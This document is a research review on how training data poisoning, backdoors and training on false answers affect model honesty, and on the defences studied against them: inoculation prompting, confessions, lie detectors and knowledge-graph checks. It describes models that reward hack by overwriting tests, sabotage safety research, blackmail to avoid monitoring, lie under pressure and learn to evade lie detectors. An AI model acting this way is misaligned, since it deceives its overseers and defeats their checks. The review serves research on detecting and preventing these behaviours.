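About 0.13 per cent of crawled pages could therefore carry outsiders' text into training, nearly twice Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of one large training set. The estimate comes from simulated insertions and one set of filters, but it suggests that judging each page as a whole is not enough. Graf and colleagues recommend treating comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post anonymously, and comparing snapshots of a page to spot sudden additions.

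False statements are harder to catch with filters that look at wording, because a false sentence can be well written. Safety filters also passed nearly all of the harmless false answers in the experiments on single facts. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from odder kinds of poison, such as text meant to trigger nonsense, but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

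A developer can also compare a model's answers with a database of established facts. Alber and colleagues did this with a knowledge graph, a network of known relationships between, for example, drugs and diseases. It flagged 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models. Standard medical benchmarks had failed to distinguish these models from clean ones. The usefulness of the check also depends on how often it raises false alarms. If 50 passages in 1,000 were harmful, it would catch about 46 of them, but if it also flagged 5 per cent of the 950 sound ones, about half of its warnings would be wrong. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a guide for clinicians, recommends such comparisons together with tests for misinformation, though it describes malicious instructions in retrieved documents as often more pressing than data poisoning.

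Checking isolated facts misses some false stories. For example, the output of one of Tian and Rizoiu's models included the correct number of bushfire arrests as part of a false story about arson. Among the models trained on the false posts, the arson story appeared most often in response to requests for a public briefing, in seven of nine answers. Defenders should therefore test a model on the tasks and decisions it will be used for and, if they can, compare the results with those of a control model trained on matching true posts.

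Someone who receives a finished model without its training data has fewer options. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights to test whether such a person could find the trigger. Three methods that search for a prompt by optimisation never found it. A simpler method tried about 24,000 candidate tokens one by one and ranked them by how often each set off the bad behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. However, the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates, so the test shows that a defender could recognise it, which is easier than discovering it.

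They also found that some backdoors changed TruthfulQA scores by up to 10 points but hardly affected scores on other general tests. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing lowered its TruthfulQA score, and those that made it more negative, in general or about one person, raised it. Even a higher score on a truthfulness test can therefore be a warning sign. But they measured these changes against a clean copy of the model trained in the same way, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

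The last kind of backdoor is the closest to a planted belief. It makes a model speak badly of one named person whenever they come up, with no special wording in the prompt. Hughes and colleagues call it the stealthiest in their collection, because searching for trigger words is useless and a defender would have to suspect the right person. False beliefs pose the same problem on a larger scale, since there are far more claims to check than people. A truthfulness probe won't help much if the model represents the claim as true. Asking the model which of its beliefs are surprising might help. Models trained on synthetic documents often named the implanted claim when asked this. No one has tried it on a model that learned the falsehood from a few thousand web pages.

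### Wrong facts, unreliability and changed character

The most realistic result of seeding the web with false statements is that a model learns a wrong fact. The most likely candidates are false claims that the model finds plausible and that few other documents contradict, such as details of a recent local event or an obscure product. A model poisoned in this way would believe the claim, so even an honest model would repeat it to anyone who asked.

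General unreliability is less likely at these doses. Zhang and colleagues found no significant loss of ability in their poisoned models. Much of the damage in the fine-tuning experiments came from long training on a narrow subject, whereas web poison arrives mixed with an enormous amount of ordinary text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) studies how much worse a model predicts clean text as the poisoned share ε grows:

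Δ(ε) = perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model − 1

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. The relationship between Δ and ε depends on model size and training length, so a share that was harmless in one model may harm another. Ordinary benchmarks could also miss subtler damage, such as a greater tendency to believe in invented things.

Poisoning poses a more serious risk to a model's character when the attacker can alter the fine-tuning data. Those data teach a model how to answer, and a small share of wrong medical answers was enough to make one Llama model less honest on some tests. Nothing so far suggests that pretraining on propaganda about Ukraine makes a model lie about medicine. Pretraining text about AI may be an exception. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that how such text portrays AI affects a model's behavior, that the effect lasts through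 assistant training, and that further fine-tuning on ordinary tasks does not bring models with different pretraining to the same level. A developer who screens web data for false claims would have no reason to remove such text, since a story about a treacherous machine needn't assert anything false.

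## What does this mean for training models to be honest?

A model can learn to say things it doesn't believe without anyone poisoning its data. Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people sometimes rate a pleasing answer above a true one. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) cites studies in which models learned to give untrue answers for this reason. Automatic grading has a similar weakness. If a model writes a program that passes the tests without solving the problem, training rewards the model for presenting that program as a solution. Researchers call this reward hacking. The LessWrong post *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes current models that oversell their work and claim to have finished before they have.

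If a grader approves a confident false answer half the time because it can't check the facts, but approves "I don't know" only a fifth of the time, training favours the false answer, whether or not the model represents it as false. Ordinary tests may miss the effect of this training. Most of the leading models that Ren and colleagues examined scored well on truthfulness benchmarks but still lied often under pressure.

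### Choosing examples and updating facts

If false training answers only replaced particular facts, developers would mainly need to check the facts. To correct a mistake, they could train on varied documents that mention the right answer and its consequences. They would have to test the model's decisions as well as its direct answers, since Tian and Rizoiu's corrected models named the right capital but couldn't use it in the game.

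General unreliability requires different precautions, because training on true facts that are new to the model can also cause it. Developers who only want to teach a style or format should use facts the model already knows. When they need to teach new facts, they can limit this effect with self-distillation.

To avoid making a model dishonest, developers need to know whether it disbelieves the answers they train it on, even when those answers are true. Say a country elects a new president after a model's training data ends. The model still represents the old president as being in office, so training it on questions whose answers name the new one teaches it to assert something it represents as false. It might be safer to change the belief first, with documents about the election and what followed, and only then train on questions. There is some support for this idea, since false answers written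 as if the claim were true had milder effects than those written under an order to be wrong, but nobody has tested it on real updates.

### Asking for the wrong answers

Developers can't always remove bad examples, especially when a model discovers a reward hack during training. With inoculation prompting, they add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model.

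The toy calculation about good and bad characters shows why this might work. A wrong trivia answer normally multiplies the odds of a bad character by 50. But a good character who follows instructions will also give wrong answers when told to, perhaps 95 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for the bad one:

with the instruction: 0.98 / 0.95 ≈ 1.03

The wrong answer now provides almost no evidence about the character. The instruction also makes the wrong answer more likely before any training, so training changes the weights less.

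*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* describes a test of this method in Anthropic's coding environments. Without it, models that learned to reward hack also cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage safety research. Adding one line that presented reward hacking as acceptable reduced this misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, even though the models still hacked more than 99 per cent of the time.

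Dubiński and colleagues applied inoculation prompting to falsehoods by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong trivia answers. Their dataset, Obvious Lies, also includes answers that Qwen3-32B wrote under the same instruction. GPT-4.1 called Mars the eleventh planet from the Sun, and Qwen called it the 47th. They then used GPT-4o to remove refusals, correct answers and any answer that hinted it was wrong, which left 6,000 questions that both models had answered falsely and confidently.

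A model has almost nothing to learn from text it would have written anyway, so the researchers first discarded every answer containing a word beginning with "a". They then trained each model on its own remaining answers and, separately, on the other model's, keeping the instruction in place. They repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tried other instructions and filters. The table shows how often the trained models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when the prompt repeated the training instruction.

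| Model and set-up | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.1% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, different filter | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, longer instruction | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, longer instruction | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Training each model on its own answers helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, but it helped Qwen only with a different filter. That filter kept 45 per cent of Qwen's answers, compared with 22 per cent for the original, so the answers it kept were probably closer to what Qwen would normally write.

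Dubiński and colleagues' experiment with more and less likely false answers supports this explanation. They trained DeepSeek on false answers with an inoculating instruction, then tested it with the same instruction in the prompt. After training on the most likely answers (average loss 0.53), only 0.2 per cent of its replies were misaligned. After training on less likely answers (average loss 1.60), 8.7 per cent were. Copies trained on the same answers without the instruction gave misaligned replies 17.9 to 24.9 per cent of the time when tested with it. Inoculation therefore helped DeepSeek even when the prompt repeated the instruction, and it helped most when the training answers resembled the model's own.

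Including the reasoning behind the answers also seems to help. When DeepSeek was trained on false answers that Qwen had written after reasoning, the rate was 6.3 per cent without the reasoning and 3.1 per cent with it. Qwen often notes in its reasoning that the user wants a wrong answer, so including the reasoning may work like a longer instruction. The 18.4 per cent in the table is less comparable because Qwen wrote those answers without reasoning.

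Some of the misaligned replies may have occurred because a prompt asking for wrong trivia answers led the model to treat every question as trivia. This can't explain all of them, because GPT-4.1 trained on Qwen's answers also gave misaligned replies under milder prompts that didn't ask for anything false. The test questions measure broad misalignment, so the experiment doesn't show how often the models lied about unrelated facts.

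### Why the misalignment comes back

Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the training context. They suggest that a model can lower its loss in two ways, by changing its behaviour in general or by changing it only in contexts like those in training. Roughly,

misalignment ≈ general change + context-specific change × resemblance to training

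Standard test questions look nothing like the training examples, so they mostly measure the first term. Inoculation prompting and some other remedies shrink that term but can leave the second in place.

In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes that contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Its TruthfulQA score, measured without any mention of fish or the sea, was the same as before training.

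Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations had a larger effect. With 20 per cent insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 22.3 per cent when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on good examples afterwards, instead of mixing them in, worked much better. After 10,000 helpful and honest answers, the rate under the coding prompt was 0.41 per cent, though this was still about ten times the rate without that prompt.

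The prompts that bring misalignment back can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Afterwards, merely telling the model to be truthful also produced misaligned answers. In another experiment, the training data included 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, and the inoculating instruction was to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without any instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the training instruction they nearly always did, and some did even when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

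Anthropic's results look better partly because the researchers tested their models without the inoculating line. Dubiński and colleagues also point out that Anthropic's models trained on their own outputs and with reasoning, and that reward hacking may be less strongly linked to evil than insecure code is. These are plausible reasons for a real difference, but developers who use inoculation prompting should still test their models with prompts like those in training, because a clean result on ordinary questions gives little information about how a model responds to such prompts.

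### Teaching conduct through documents

An instruction has to accompany each training example, whereas a belief could in principle protect a model during later training that the developer doesn't control. Synthetic documents seem a natural way to give a model such a belief, since they can change how it behaves even if they contain no examples of the behaviour.

Training a model on false statements about its character can make them partly true. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 study from Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two fictional accounts of Claude, one in which it never reward hacks and one in which it often does. They further trained pretrained models on documents based on one of these accounts, then gave them tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as by hiding a phone's faults in a review. The largest model cheated in 4.7 per cent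 of cases before this training, 9.1 per cent after the documents about a cheating Claude and 3.5 per cent after those about an honest one.

The worst effects mostly disappeared after realistic assistant training, which removed the rise in attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code and nearly all of the rise in deception. Some milder effects remained, such as small increases in cheating. In another experiment, assistant training first made reward seeking rare in all the models. When the researchers then rewarded cheating, the models that had read about a cheating Claude sought reward much more than the others. Documents can therefore influence what a model learns later, even when their effect isn't visible at first.

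Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to use this influence for protection. They wrote roughly 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and ordinary web text, it described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, and approved more of its own hacks. By the usual behavioural tests of belief depth, the training had successfully implanted the belief.

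They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could earn the reward only by cheating. If it really considered cheating harmless, learning to cheat shouldn't have changed its character. Yet it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. On a scale that averaged ten measures, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When every score in one group exceeds every score in the other, the probability of such a split by chance is

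1 / C(9, 4) = 1 / 126 ≈ 0.008

In the same environment, an inoculating instruction kept misalignment close to the level of models that never learned to cheat.

Part of the difference was there before the reinforcement learning. The documents alone had made the model more willing to use blackmail to stop a system that would monitor it. But the main result held when the researchers left out the blackmail test.

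Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to break an existing association between cheating and bad character. To test whether documents could create a new association, they trained a model on about 19,000 documents that linked reward hacking with judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, it reasoned about ethics in that way much more often. Cheating alone, or the documents alone, had little effect. Their explanation is consistent with how hard it is to implant claims that conflict with much of what a model knows. It is tentative because they used only one model and one training environment, and the original documents may have strengthened the link between cheating and misbehaviour by discussing it so much.

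The experiment adds a useful test of belief, because a model can assert, apply and defend a claim but still learn from later training as if it didn't believe that claim.

Documents about good conduct may also have little effect outside situations like those they describe. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the stories published with *Alignment Pretraining*, in which an AI chooses either a good or a bad action. The researchers trained two versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, each on 230,000 stories of one kind, then taught both to reason through mathematics, coding and other problems. On multiple-choice questions close to the stories, the model trained on good conduct did best and the one trained on bad conduct did worst. When the models acted as agents in realistic tasks, these two and a model trained on no stories all did about equally well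 on average.

In ordinary conversations, models trained on either kind of story behaved at least as well as the untreated model. OpenAI suggests that a story's topic may matter more than whether the AI in it behaves well. These results limit the earlier finding that such text has lasting effects, but they come from one model and one set of stories, and the later training included no safety training.

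### Rewarding a model for owning up

OpenAI has also tried rewarding honesty separately from success. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model answers a request and then writes a confession. The confession states what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any doubts or judgement calls. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and an admission of cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer.

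The method doesn't require a perfect judge. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, while a trick has a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader. Cheating then earns more. In the confession, a false denial may also fool the judge half the time, but the model can easily show how it cheated. If the judge accepts that admission 90 per cent of the time, honesty earns more:

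| | Honest | Dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Confession | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Barak and colleagues tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. They asked the model for letters whose sentences alternated between exactly 12 and 18 words. The model learned to fool the judge by writing "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. As training went on, the judge missed more of these failures in the answers, but the model came to report them in its confessions in nearly every case, even though the same judge scored those too.

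It is less clear whether the method makes models more honest in general. When a model had misbehaved, training mainly led it to name the misbehaviour and admit breaking a requirement, where before it had expressed uncertainty. Greater honesty could explain this change, but so could more careful checking. Failures to confess came more often from confusion than from intentional misbehaviour, so a model that sincerely believes an implanted falsehood would have nothing to confess. A model also confesses after it has misbehaved, and it may not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

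Another approach is to train the model directly on honest answers to prompts that encourage deception. This should work only if the model would otherwise have lied, because training barely changes a model that already gives the honest answer.

*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025* summarises an Anthropic comparison of such methods on 32 models, each dishonest in some way. Training on honest answers unrelated to the tests raised the average honesty rate from 27 to 52 per cent, and adding suitable prompts raised it to 65 per cent. The same review describes a study in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 examples of admitting factual errors. The model then admitted to hidden goals in quite different tasks, though it still pursued those goals. This is encouraging evidence that honesty, like misalignment, can generalise from narrow training.

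Lie detection was harder to improve. Anthropic's team measured how often a method ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random true statement, where guessing would score 0.5. Asking a model whether its own statement was true scored 0.82, and truthfulness probes scored lower. The best method, which put the same question to a model trained for honesty, scored 0.88. In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic found cases where detectors trained for the task barely beat ordinary prompting, and noted that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

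Steering did poorly in the 2025 comparison, but a newer method from Herbster and colleagues, which changes activations only when they look dishonest, looks more promising. *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* gives further results for this method. On a set of models built to hide a secret, it raised the rate at which investigators discovered the secret from 40 to 85 per cent.

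Some of the models in tests like these may not have been lying. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, shows that models trained to lie often don't believe the opposite of what they say, which lying requires. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learned the answer as a reflex, according to a LessWrong post of the same name about the study. The post reports only limited evidence of a contrary belief in most of seven families of such models. The researchers therefore built 13 models whose written reasoning confirms what they believe. Until other studies also check what their models believe, a lie detector's poor score could mean either that the detector failed or that the model wasn't lying.

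Developers can also use lie detectors during training, which carries the risk that a model learns to evade them. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, study a method that picks out suspicious answers for closer checking while people label the training data. Earlier work on the method used a detector that caught about 68 per cent of lies, and found that the result depended on a penalty for moving away from the original model:

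training goal = average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

*Avoiding AI Deception* reports that when β, the weight of the penalty, was zero, as many as 95 per cent of answers were deceptive, and the model had learned lies that the detector missed. The rate fell to as little as 25 per cent when β was 0.5. The penalty protects honesty only if the original model was honest.

### Implanting falsehoods on purpose

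Researchers have good reasons to implant some false beliefs. An evaluator can learn how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it. A developer can replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors, as Wang and colleagues did with ricin. Researchers also need models with known lies or hidden goals to test whether their detection methods work.

Training on documents is the better way to prepare a model for a test of unobserved behaviour, because the model has to believe the false claim. In a test of a lie detector, the model has to assert the false claim while still believing the truth, so training on documents could ruin the test by changing the belief. In both cases, researchers have to check what the model believes, and *Shallow Beliefs* suggests that the usual checks aren't always enough.

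If a model behaves badly in a test after being trained on false documents, the cause may be a side effect of the training rather than the implanted belief. Models trained on a single false fact became more likely to believe in invented things. In the Anthropic study, Hu, Wright and colleagues noticed that training on synthetic documents made models less capable. Comparing the model with a matched copy trained on true documents would help to distinguish the two causes, although true documents about whether anyone is testing the model may be difficult to write.

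The objection about trust is that developers may one day need a model to believe them. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) argues that people and advanced AI systems could both gain from making deals, if the systems can recognise an honest offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that this is hard for AI systems, because people control much of what the systems remember and perceive, and already test them in made-up situations.

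Suppose a developer offers a misaligned model a payment for revealing its real goals. If the model values the payment at 10 and the secret at 2, it should accept only if the chance q that the offer is real satisfies

10q > 2, or q > 0.2

If developers run nine fictional versions of this offer for every real one, the probability q that an offer is real is 0.1, and the model should refuse them all. The developer would then lose the information even when the offer was real. Implanting false beliefs makes this problem worse than fictional prompts do, because the model can't treat even its own knowledge as independent evidence.

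*Being honest with AIs* proposes, among other things, a rule against deceiving AI systems about deals. It doesn't conclude that developers should stop using made-up situations, which are valuable for studying behaviour. A rule this narrow seems a reasonable compromise for implanted beliefs too. Researchers could still implant false facts about cakes or chemistry in copies that nobody deploys, but never false beliefs about which promises a developer will keep. The rule would have to be public and developers would have to follow it consistently, since later models will probably be trained on accounts of these experiments.
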